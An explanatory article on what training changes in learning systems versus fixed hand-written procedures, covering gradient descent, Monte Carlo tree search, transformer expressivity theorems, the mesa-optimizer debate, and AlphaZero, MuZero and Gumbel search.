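# Can a learning system change how it searches and how it learns?

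## What training changes in a learning system and what it leaves fixed

A trained AI system combines numbers, called parameters or weights, with procedures written by programmers. Training adjusts the numbers and leaves the procedures unchanged. These procedures can include the way the system looks ahead before it acts and the rule by which experience alters the weights. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned to judge positions by playing against itself, but people wrote the tree search that used those judgements, and training did not change the code. A human player can change what she believes about a position, how she looks for a move and how she studies. Researchers who work on meta-learning, learned search and self-improving programs ask how far a machine can do the same.

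### Gradient descent

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) treats a neural network as a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The programmer chooses the operations and their order, and training sets the parameters from data. Training needs a loss, which is a single number measuring how wrong the output is, and a gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. Each derivative measures how fast the loss changes as that parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. According to Blondel and Roulet, methods that try out values and compare results without using derivatives scale to about ten parameters, while gradient methods scale to billions.

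A network with one parameter, θ, can illustrate a training step. The network multiplies its input by θ, which starts at 2. For the input 2 it returns 4, but the correct answer is 6. The loss, here the squared error, is 4, and its derivative with respect to θ is −8, so a slightly larger θ would reduce the error. The usual rule subtracts the derivative times a small step size from θ. With a step size of 0.1, θ becomes 2.8, the output 5.6 and the loss 0.16. The step changes only θ and leaves the multiplication, the loss function, the step size and the choice of training example fixed.

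Reinforcement learning uses similar methods to train a system that acts. The environment returns rewards for actions, and training adjusts the system's policy (its probability of choosing each action in each situation) to increase the expected total reward.

### Why the gradient reaches the weights and not the program

Let f_θ stand for the network with parameters θ, and A for the programmed procedure that uses it. On an input x, the system's behaviour is

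A(f_θ, x).

For the one-parameter network, A simply returns the output. In a game program, A may consult f_θ many times before it settles on a move. Training is a separate line:

θ_new = U(θ, ∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and U, the update rule, turns it into new parameters. In the example, U subtracted 0.1 times the gradient.

The loss can have a derivative with respect to θ because θ can change by arbitrarily small amounts. One can change θ from 2 to 2.001, compute the loss again, and divide the change in the loss by the change in θ. As the change in θ shrinks, this ratio approaches the derivative. A is program text and can't be varied this way, because no program lies a thousandth of the way from "take the average" to "take the maximum" until somebody defines one. Some numbers in the code, such as a time limit, could vary smoothly, but the gradient has entries only for those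 the programmer declared as parameters.

Choices within the code are a further obstacle. Suppose a program runs one routine if a score exceeds zero and another if it does not. Raising the score from 3 to 3.001 changes nothing, because the same routine runs, so the derivative is zero. At zero, the output jumps and there is no derivative. Blondel and Roulet call the derivatives on either side of the jump well defined but uninformative. Software for computing gradients also records only the routine that ran, as *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) explains, so the gradient carries no information about what the other routine would have produced.

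The loss is computed from θ before U updates it, so only later losses show whether U was a good rule. In the example, the loss after one update with step size γ is (16γ − 2)². Its derivative at γ = 0.1 is −12.8, so a somewhat larger step would have reduced the loss further, and γ = 0.125 would have reduced it to zero. Finding this out takes an additional procedure that differentiates the loss after the update with respect to γ. Meta-learning, the training of a system to improve how it learns, generally works this way, with an outer loop that adjusts an inner learner. Somebody has to write the outer loop, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) observe in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that meta-learning usually moves the dependence on human engineering up to the design of the meta-learning algorithm.

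### A search with a constant and an average

A system searches when it generates several candidates, evaluates them and chooses among them. The forum post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses much the same definition and gives a thermostat as an example of a system that does not search. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) searches over sequences of moves, and *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo et al., 2022) breaks it into four steps. The program first selects a path from the current position through the tree of moves it has already examined. It then expands the tree by adding a new position at the end of that path. Next, it estimates the new position's value, either by simulating the rest of the game or by using a trained network. Finally, it backs up the result by revising the value of every position along the path.

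When it selects, the program picks the move with the highest score

average result + c · √(ln n / k),

where n counts the visits to the position and k the visits to the move. The second term favours neglected moves, and the constant c sets how strongly. When it backs up, the program gives a position the average of its moves' results, weighted by visits. Suppose a position has had ten visits: six went to move a, with an average result of 0.7, and four to move b, with 0.2. The position is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

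The constant c is already a number, so it is easy to make it a parameter, but it is hard to tune by gradient. With c at 1.41, move a scores about 1.58 and move b about 1.27. The next visit goes to a, as it would for any c below roughly 3.6, so small changes to c don't affect the choice. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, had the same difficulty with AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, because its win rate was not a differentiable function of its search constants. They tuned three to ten constants at a time with a separate procedure, Bayesian optimization, which plays a batch of games at one setting, fits a statistical model to the win rates observed so far and proposes the next setting to try. Before AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol, tuning raised the program's win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%, and the search constants it found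 were far from those that engineers had set by hand. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo Zero got its constants by the same method, and AlphaZero reused them.

Replacing the average with a maximum would value the position at 0.7 instead of 0.5. The average tends to underestimate a position because it counts visits to poor moves that a good player would avoid. The maximum tends to overestimate it because it picks out lucky results. Dam and colleagues note that programs usually average when there are few simulations, and that the maximum is favoured more when there are many. No value of c turns one rule into the other, so switching rules requires editing the program.

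An edit such as replacing an average with a maximum can become an adjustable number if someone writes both options into the program. The simplest way is a blend, (1 − λ) × average + λ × maximum, whose derivative with respect to λ is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in the example. Dam and colleagues use the power mean, which raises each result to the power p, averages, and takes the p-th root. In the example, this gives the ordinary average of 0.5 at p = 1, 0.56 at p = 2 and 0.67 at p = 10, and it approaches the maximum as p grows. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) extends blending to any if-else choice and to loops. Blondel and Roulet point out that the program must then run both branches every time. Blending is also limited to what the formula contains. For example, no value of p gives recent visits more weight than old ones, because nobody wrote that rule into the formula.

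### The usual fixed procedures

A search is only one of the parts that programmers commonly write and training leaves alone.

| Fixed procedure | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search at use time | Which candidates the system considers, how it compares them, when it stops | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Update rule (U) | How a gradient becomes a change of the weights | Subtract 0.1 times the gradient |
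| Architecture | Which operations the network contains and how they connect | The number of layers |
| Objective | What counts as error or reward | Squared error; a won game |
| Data pipeline | Which examples reach training, and in what order | Keep only solutions that pass a check |
| Harness | What a language model sees, which tools it can call, when a task ends | Code that shortens a long conversation |

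A fixed step in the harness, the hand-written program around a language model, can keep a system from finding a document it needs. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answered questions by searching a document collection twice. The code for the second search only restated the question. When asked who produced the film *Blow Out*, the system never reached the document about the producer, George Litto, in 128 runs. A rewritten harness used the name found in the first search for the second one. With the same model weights, the system then reached the document in 125 of 128 runs and gave the right answer in 122.

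Results like this one don't show that the harness is the main limit in general. On the hard questions of the same benchmark, rewriting the harness raised the share of questions solved at least once in 128 attempts from 70.73% to at most 73.17%, while a model four times as large reached 78.05% with the original harness. Estimates of how much a harness matters also vary widely. *Meta-Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold performance gap between harnesses used with the same model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that on a set of hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, about as many as rerunning the same system. An average like this can hide a task that is impossible with a particular harness, but it suggests that such tasks are uncommon.

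Whether the weights or the harness limits a system more depends on the task. In *WHALE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved the weights and the harness of small language models separately and then in alternation. In question answering, rewriting the harness alone raised the share of runs that retrieved a document containing the answer from 26.88% to 60.61%, whereas training the weights improved retrieval only modestly. In mathematics, rewriting the harness alone reached 0.42% accuracy, compared with 15.42% for training the weights. The untrained model usually kept generating text until it reached the length limit, and no edit to the harness fixed this. Alternating between the two worked better than either alone in all three domains tested. The data, the checker that scored answers and the rules of the environment stayed fixed throughout.

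### How a fixed procedure can still change

Programmers can give the procedure parameters, such as c, λ and p, and let training or tuning set them. This is the easiest kind of change to make but also the narrowest, because the system can reach only the variants the programmers wrote in.

A network can also learn, within its weights, to do work that a programmed search would otherwise do. This changes f_θ but leaves A as it is. AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), an interview with one of the researchers involved, discusses evidence that a chess network looks ahead even though it picks each move in a single pass, with no tree search around it. Training does not always produce such a substitute. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* describes attempts to teach a language model to search by trial and error in its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes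 before an answer. A search program solved 71% of the test problems, which were cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for digits. The model solved between 1% and 7% across eleven ways of laying out the steps, although nearly all its lines of arithmetic were correct.

The remaining route is an outer loop that rewrites the code, and for most of the field's history people have done that rewriting. AlphaGo's search judged positions by mixing an estimate from the value network with one from a roll-out, a fast play-through to the end of the game. From version to version, the optimizer moved the mixing ratio towards the network. Chen and colleagues report that this eventually led the team to abandon roll-outs, which people then removed from the code.

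In *Meta-Harness*, a language-model agent rewrites the harness by repeatedly reading earlier versions with their scores and logs and writing a new one. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model that uses the harness rewrites it, while the model's weights and the evaluator stay fixed. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) includes harness edits among the actions of a model in training, which moves the boundary between the trained and written parts of the system.

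All of these arrangements leave something fixed, even if it is only the test that decides which edits survive. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) argues that this is a general problem with self-improving agents, because people usually specify the improvement loop, and a static loop can become less effective as the agent grows more capable. Self-referential networks, which update all their own weights, are meant to leave less fixed.

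### Behaviour, search and learning

Descriptions of self-improving AI often conflate three claims: that a system changed its behaviour, that it changed how it searches, and that it changed how it learns. The claim about behaviour is the weakest because it holds for any update that alters A(f_θ, x) for some input x, as practically all training does.

A change in how the system searches is harder to establish, because the course of a search depends on both the network and the program. After training, f_θ favours different moves, so A grows a different tree even though the rules for selecting, backing up and stopping are the same. Showing that the search itself changed requires identifying a different rule, in the code or in the network's computation.

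A change in how a system learns shows up in how much it gains from new experience. The natural test is to give an old and a new version equal practice on a task unfamiliar to both and compare how much each improves, since a higher starting score may only mean that the new version already knew more. Even if the new version improves more, the test doesn't show what changed. Some meta-learning methods leave U unchanged and look for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn a new task. In in-context learning, a network can improve within a single input while its weights stay the same, because examples or feedback early in the input change how it handles the rest. Kirsch and Schmidhuber point out that the contents of such a network's memory affect both its next output and how it later changes that memory, so it can modify its own learning as it runs. Ordinary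 training with an unchanged U can therefore produce a new way of learning, though whatever the network learns in context is lost when its memory clears.

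## Theory: which procedures a network could contain and which ones training would find

A network can replace a programmed search only if three conditions hold: some setting of its weights carries out the search procedure, running that procedure takes a tolerable amount of computation, and gradient descent finds that setting. Proving the first condition does not prove the other two.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes touched on all of these conditions in a forum post, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) as his example. He wrote that AlphaZero searches because DeepMind's engineers programmed it to, not because a generic network learned to search during training. He accepted that a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into itself at every step, can in principle emulate any algorithm. He objected mainly that this would be inefficient,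 because the network would use parallel hardware to imitate a serial computer, then use that imitation to run a highly parallel algorithm. He guessed that this might be a million times less efficient than an engineer's code. He also doubted that training would converge on MCTS. Byrnes offered the post with very low confidence and soon narrowed this claim in response to criticism. In 2023 he added a notice that readers should not assume he still agreed with even most of the post.

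### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Byrnes's main subject was the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a list of numbers. Each layer updates all the lists at once, first using a mechanism called attention to bring information into each list from others, then applying a small calculation to each list separately. The programmer fixes the number of layers, and Byrnes argued that this limits how long the network can deliberate, whereas a person can keep thinking about a hard problem.

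In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on which problems transformers can solve. They compared transformers with threshold circuits, whose gates each count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The theorem covers transformers that have a fixed number of layers and store each number in roughly log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. Threshold circuits of constant depth can simulate any such transformer with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with n. The class of problems that these circuits can solve is called TC⁰. If a problem lies outside TC⁰, no transformer covered by the theorem can solve it for all input lengths, however it is trained.

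One example of the difficulty is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups as someone swaps them. The ball's position after each swap depends on its position before, so the obvious method takes one step per swap. Complexity theorists widely believe that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot do this for arbitrarily long sequences of swaps, although nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal list harder problems that these circuits cannot solve if similar unproved assumptions hold, including solving systems of linear equations and AI planning.

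The theorem concerns exact solutions and inputs that grow without limit, so a transformer may still solve short instances or get most long ones right. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that the theory treats input length as unbounded, while a real model has a fixed context window, for example 256,000 tokens. The theorem also assumes that the network answers immediately, so it does not cover a language model that reads its own earlier output.

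Merrill and Sabharwal say the limit comes from designing transformers to process all their tokens in parallel, which makes large-scale training practical but leaves few successive steps. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits. Gradient descent cannot trade some of that parallelism for more steps, because the architecture fixes the number of layers.

A network with fixed weights can still run different procedures if they are described in its input. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that takes the description of a circuit as part of its input and correctly computes the circuit's output, provided that the circuit is shallow enough.

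### Chain of thought and external memory

A model that writes intermediate tokens and reads them back can perform more sequential steps without more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured this gain by comparing transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. In their construction, each new token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then uses attention to retrieve the last symbol written there. The transformer therefore needs only t tokens to simulate t steps.

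How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the length of the input, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory of about log n, a slight extension if any |
| About n | Any task that a finite-state machine can do, such as following the ball under the cups |
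| About n² | Whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The upper limits hold for standard transformers, but the constructions that show what a transformer can do assume a slightly idealised one: attention spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects, no token attends to itself, and the step that rescales the numbers in each layer is slightly more general than usual. Other assumptions lead to similar conclusions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues that, even with finite precision, a chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise require proportionally many layers.

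These constructions use weights chosen to suit the proof. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) instead used an existing language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. A deterministic model that reads a bounded input is equivalent to a finite-state machine, so he gave it an external memory. A short program fetched a prompt from the memory, passed it to the model, picked out any instructions in the model's output for storing a value, and fetched the next prompt. He restricted this program to simple pattern matching so that it could not do the computing itself. The combined system simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which can run any program. Schuurmans proved this by checking the model's response in all 29 cases that could arise.

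Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle. The method did not work with every model he tried. He also could not get reliable answers to conditionals of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so he used plain if-then statements instead.

A year later, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the need for external memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* by using the text itself as a queue. The model reads a stretch near the front, its output goes to the end, and the reading window moves forward by one symbol. They showed that 2,027 rules for such a queue are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, and found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. When the input is longer than the context window, this procedure differs from ordinary text generation because the output goes to the end of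 the whole string instead of directly after the text the model has just read.

A universal machine can run any program, so in principle both systems could run MCTS. A person would still have to write the program, as Schuurmans and his colleagues wrote the prompts and the loops around the models. The language model in these experiments acts as a processor, and its ability to execute a search program is not evidence that it would come up with one.

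Merrill and Sabharwal also distinguish what a transformer can express from what training would teach it. Their upper limits apply to learning as well, since a network cannot learn what it cannot express. But their constructions do not show that training would teach a transformer to use its intermediate steps effectively. Attempts to teach a model to solve cryptarithms by trial and error were largely unsuccessful, which shows how far training can fall short of what a network can express.

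### What a search costs inside a network

Suppose each player in a game has three options at every turn and a program looks ten moves ahead. The tree of possible moves has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 final positions, or leaves. To choose a move, the program assigns each leaf a value and works backwards, taking the best of three values where it moves and the worst of three where its opponent does. This takes 59,048 comparisons if it does them one at a time. But positions at the same level can be evaluated independently, so hardware that can handle a whole level at once needs only ten successive steps. Looking twenty moves ahead doubles the number of steps to twenty but increases the number of leaves to about 3.5 billion.

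Width and serial depth are therefore separate resources, and different systems run short of different ones. A transformer with fifty layers has enough depth to compare ten levels, even after allowing ten more steps to generate the positions, but fitting 59,049 leaves into the width of its layers is difficult. A chain of thought can handle the positions one by one, but the whole tree has 88,573 of them. At ten tokens each, writing them out would take about 886,000 tokens, more than three times the context window that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example.

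MCTS reduces width by examining only promising branches, but it needs more depth. Each simulation chooses its path using the averages from earlier ones, so a thousand simulations take a thousand sequential steps unless some run in parallel on out-of-date averages.

We cannot use the expressivity theorems to test Byrnes's guess of a millionfold slowdown, because complexity classes ignore constant factors, even ones that large. In his route, parallel hardware imitates a serial computer that imitates a parallel algorithm. The ten-move example suggests that a network could instead use the parallel hardware directly, by spreading the levels of the tree over its layers.

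In the comments on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, the writer Gwern pointed to TreeQN as a practical example. This existing network builds a tree of possible actions and plans over it using operations that gradient descent can train through, and it runs on ordinary hardware without anything like a millionfold slowdown. Gwern also argued that a network can match a program that searches without searching itself, because a game program's policy network is strong on its own and search mostly corrects its occasional blind spots. Gwern was willing to bet that a larger policy network, given ten to a thousand times more computation, could match the play of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, with its tree search. Another commenter objected that the MuZero paper had not tested chess or Go without the search, and that AlphaGo Zero's network was not very strong without it.

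Byrnes gave up his general claim about all networks built from operations such as matrix multiplication, which he now considered too vague. He wrote that he should have said only that, for any particular architecture, some kinds of information processing are impossible or extremely inefficient. He noted that people had deliberately put indexing operations specific to trees into TreeQN's code. If the toolkit of neural networks includes such operations, it can express many more algorithms efficiently than he had thought. He also became less inclined to think an automated search through everything the toolkit can express was feasible. Gwern replied that an automated search need not discover anything as intricate as MCTS if it can discover that adding ten layers helps.

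TreeQN shows that a neural network can do tree planning with a practical amount of computation. It is weak evidence about whether training would discover tree planning, since people designed the tree and gradient descent only trained its parameters. Gwern's second argument doesn't settle this question either, because a larger network that performs as well as a search program may have learned to look ahead, or may have learned to judge positions so well that looking ahead adds little.

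### Whether gradient descent would find a search

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detector at every place in an image. A fully connected layer can reproduce a convolutional one if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat in the right pattern, but ordinary training has little reason to settle on those weights. A commenter on Byrnes's post went further, remarking that gradient descent cannot turn a fully connected network into a convolutional one. Similarly, a network might be able to contain a learned search that ordinary training has little reason to find.

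*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes the best-known argument that training would find a network that itself runs an optimization algorithm. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer. It calls the training algorithm the base optimizer, because that algorithm searches through possible parameters for those that perform well. Most trained networks need not be mesa-optimizers. An image classifier, for example, is a product of optimization but does not generally optimize anything when it labels a picture.

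"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives compression as a reason to expect mesa-optimizers in some tasks. Good performance may require very complex behaviour, while training tends to favour simpler learned algorithms. Storing the right response to every situation would take a great deal of information, but a network that stored a way to find good responses could produce the same behaviour from a shorter description. It could also work out important features of its surroundings as it ran, so training would not have to build them all in.

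*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training doesn't reward brevity. The usual measure of a program's simplicity, the length of its shortest description, ignores running time. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, however, adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed. The post gives an illustrative budget of at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search takes up part of this budget that the network could otherwise use for a better direct policy.

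Under such a budget, the ten-move tree would run short of memory. Its ten levels of comparison fit easily into 50 steps, and 100 million operations allow about 1,700 for each leaf. But 100 kilobytes spread over 59,049 leaves is less than two bytes each, enough for a rough score but far too little to describe a position. A five-move tree has only 243 leaves, so each could have about 400 bytes. The fixed budget therefore severely limits wide, deep searches, but is much less restrictive for short searches or those that use learned judgement to discard most moves immediately.

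According to the post, training might still favour search in tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where no good shortcut exists. Its argument also does not apply to goal-directed behaviour that involves no comparison of candidates, such as a thermostat's. Human evolution is often cited as a case of one optimizer producing another, but the post argues that it differs from network training because limited room in a genome favours short descriptions, while modern networks have far more parameters than they need.

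In the comments, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected to how the post uses the word "search". He counts as search any general method that accepts a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, whether or not it tries many candidates. People who solve hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, which Wentworth considers a more advanced form of search. The post's author replied that a person who directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities is not doing anything very search-like.

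Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "search". A network could learn general problem-solving methods, as Wentworth expects, while evaluating few candidates, as the post predicts. The narrower definition is more useful for asking whether a network can replace AlphaZero's tree search, because the programmers wrote that search as a procedure for generating and comparing moves.

One disagreement is about which kind of simplicity training favours. A commenter defended the compression argument by saying that more settings of the weights can produce a simple behaviour than a complicated one. Training from a random start is then more likely to end at a simple behaviour, even though gradient descent never measures description length. The author replied that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, with a low norm, rather than functions with short descriptions.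 He gave the example of a model that is just a square table of numbers. Almost no random table has a description shorter than itself, so the tendency towards short descriptions would be vanishingly weak in such a model. The example disproves a universal rule, but it shows little about how strong the tendency is in a transformer, which is far more complex than a single table.

### Leaving more of a design to training

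If gradient descent will not invent a search, programmers can write one and let training adjust more of it. In a separate forum exchange about AI design, one participant suspected that exposing part of a system to gradient descent, at almost any level, improves performance on the main metrics, but that the gain may be small. Go programs that rely on training far outplay those designed entirely by hand, but MuZero, which leaves more to training than AlphaZero does, is only somewhat better than AlphaZero. Where the gain is small, the participant thought a designed part may be preferable, because its designer can explain why it should work, whereas we know only that a part found by optimization did well when tested.

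A second participant questioned whether one can tell designed systems from learned ones. They argued that if AlphaZero counts as partly designed because of its tree search, then so does OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, because people designed the update rule that trained it. The first participant accepted this and suggested that only biological evolution involves no design at any level.

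Adding a trainable parameter to a program cannot raise the lowest achievable training loss if some value of that parameter restores the original program. The weight λ, which blends an average with a maximum, does this when set to zero. But gradient descent may not find the best value, and a value that lowers the training loss may perform worse on new positions.

Researchers have to measure how these considerations balance in an actual system. No theorem states how much extra training would make up for removing a game program's search, so researchers can estimate it only by training networks of different sizes and testing them with and without the search. Strong play does not show whether a network looks ahead or recognises good positions without doing so, because both can lead to the same move. To distinguish them, researchers have to alter the network's internal representation of a future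 move and see whether its present choice changes.

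## Game programs: a trained network inside a programmed search

AlphaZero's trained and programmed parts are clearly separate, so it is a good case for measuring what each contributes. The network takes one position at a time and returns a probability for every move and an estimate of the result. The program around it chooses which positions to give the network, combines the estimates and picks the move. The program also produces the network's training data, so training depends on the quality of the search.

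### AlphaZero's loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes the network as (p, v) = f_θ(s). For a position s, p contains the probability of each move and v predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move of a training game, the program runs 800 simulations, each following the four steps of MCTS.

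In the selection step, the program follows the move with the highest score

average result + c · P · √n / (1 + k).

As before, n and k are the numbers of visits to the position and to the move. P is the probability that the network gives the move, so the search tries likely moves first and unlikely ones later. The constant c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with n. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports these settings and keeps AlphaZero's search constants for board games.

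When the path reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree, evaluates it with one run of the network and no roll-out, and backs up the value v along the path. During training, the program adds random noise to P in the current position so that it sometimes tries moves that the network rates as unlikely.

After the last simulation, the program picks a move at random in proportion to the visits each one received. When the game ends, it records the result z. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets. The target for v is z, and the target for p is π, the share of the visits that went to each move. The loss is

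(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term, called the cross-entropy, is smallest when p equals π. Gradient descent lowers the loss, the program plays new games with the updated network, and the cycle repeats. For chess, this took nine hours, 44 million games and about 5,000 specialised processors.

The cycle improves play if the search's visit shares are a better guide to good moves than the network's own probabilities. Training the network to match those shares then gives the next search a better start. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

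Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which values a position by assuming the best move for each side. Silver and colleagues argue that such a search carries the network's largest error to the top of the tree, whereas averaging evaluations lets errors cancel. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) notes that Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network but still uses alpha-beta. An engine rating list from April 2026, cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, at 3444.

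### What MuZero learns and what stays programmed

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognise finished games. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, learns a substitute for the rules in all three uses. One part of its network turns the observed board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state and the expected reward. A third part computes move probabilities and a value from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

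To train these parts, the program starts from a position in a recorded game and feeds in the next five moves the players made. It compares the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities with the recorded targets, then adjusts all the parts together by gradient descent. The hidden state can represent the game in any way that makes these predictions accurate, and it does not have to resemble a board.

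People still designed the selection formula and the averaging, set the formula's constants and the number of simulations, and chose visit counts as a training target. MuZero also consults the true list of legal moves in the current position, but not deeper in the search tree. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set records across 57 Atari video games without being given their rules.

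MuZero thus moved knowledge of the game from the program into the weights but kept the same search method. Researchers have since changed the search by hand to suit new problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several such variants, including Sampled MuZero, which considers only a sample of the possible actions when there are too many to compare, and Stochastic MuZero, which adds chance events to the search tree.

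### A search that makes its network worse

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves in which a search chooses worse than the network alone. Suppose the network gives moves a, b and c the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Drawing a move at random from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses two simulations to try the two most likely moves, a and b, and then plays the better one earns 0 because it never tries c.

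AlphaZero's selection formula is more complex than this rule but has the same problem with this example. If the first simulation goes to a and the program adds no noise, the second goes to b, the third to a again, and only the fourth to c. With two simulations, a and b each get half the visits, so the training target is 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c.

The training target now contains the search's error. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw score for a move is p − π. For c, the only good move, this is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, so gradient descent lowers its score. A network that fitted the target perfectly would earn 0 instead of 0.2, and the next search would be even less likely to try c. Gradient descent is working correctly, since it reduces the loss, but the loss measures the distance from a bad target.

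More simulations remove the problem in this example. After four simulations, the target for c is 0.25, and after 800, more than 95% of the visits go to c. Danihelka and colleagues agree that AlphaZero works well with many simulations, but they also wanted to train with few. A full-sized Go board has 362 moves, and they trained with as few as two simulations on a smaller board. AlphaZero's random noise would sometimes make the search try c, but the noise does not guarantee that the search improves on the network.

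The replacement method draws a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution for each move and adds it to the logarithm of the probability the network gives that move. Taking the move with the highest sum is equivalent to sampling a move from the network's probabilities, and taking the top two is equivalent to sampling two different moves. The search tries those two, adds to each sum a term that increases with the value it found for that move, and plays the move with the higher total.

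Without the value term, this procedure would play a move sampled from the network, worth 0.2 on average. Adding the value term can change the choice only to a move of equal or higher value, so the average cannot fall. In the example, the pair includes c with probability 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.086, or about 0.49. With the weight that Danihelka and colleagues give the value term, the program almost always plays c when it has tried that move, so it earns about 0.49 on average.

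The training target also changed. Previously, a move that the search did not try got a target of zero. Now the program assumes that such a move is worth the network's average value for the position. For example, the search may have tried moves a and b, and found each worth 0, but not tried c. If the network's average value is 0.2, the program assumes that c is worth 0.2, and the new target raises c's probability.

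Danihelka and colleagues replaced five rules that govern how the program samples moves to try, divides simulations among them, picks the move to play, sets the training target and selects moves deeper in the tree. The resulting programs, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, matched the best results in Go, chess and Atari, and did much better than their predecessors when both ran few simulations. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes a similar gain in a puzzle game with random events. A version with the Gumbel rules learned well from two simulations per move, while Stochastic MuZero apparently could not learn.

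MuZero can sometimes learn even with a small search budget. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the original version on Ms. Pac-Man with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions, and were surprised that it still learned an effective policy. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) points out that the guarantee behind the Gumbel rules assumes reliable value estimates and correct backups. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tests further changes to this part of the search in chess and 9×9 Go.

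### How much of the search a network can absorb

A network that copies a good search for long enough may play well without it. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this by varying the number of simulations that a fully trained MuZero used for each move. In Atari games, it already played well with a single simulation, which means following the network's probabilities. More simulations helped slightly, up to around 100. In Go, play kept improving with thinking times of up to ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training. They suggest that the network had internalised the benefits of search, and that searching may have helped less in Atari because the learned model was less accurate there.

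A search can supply training targets, choose the moves that generate training data, and choose moves in the final test. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated these uses in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* by training versions of MuZero that used search for some of them and not others. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robot control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. Search helped most during learning, by supplying better targets and generating more useful data. Except in the hardest reasoning tasks, shallow trees did as well as more complex methods, and looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go.

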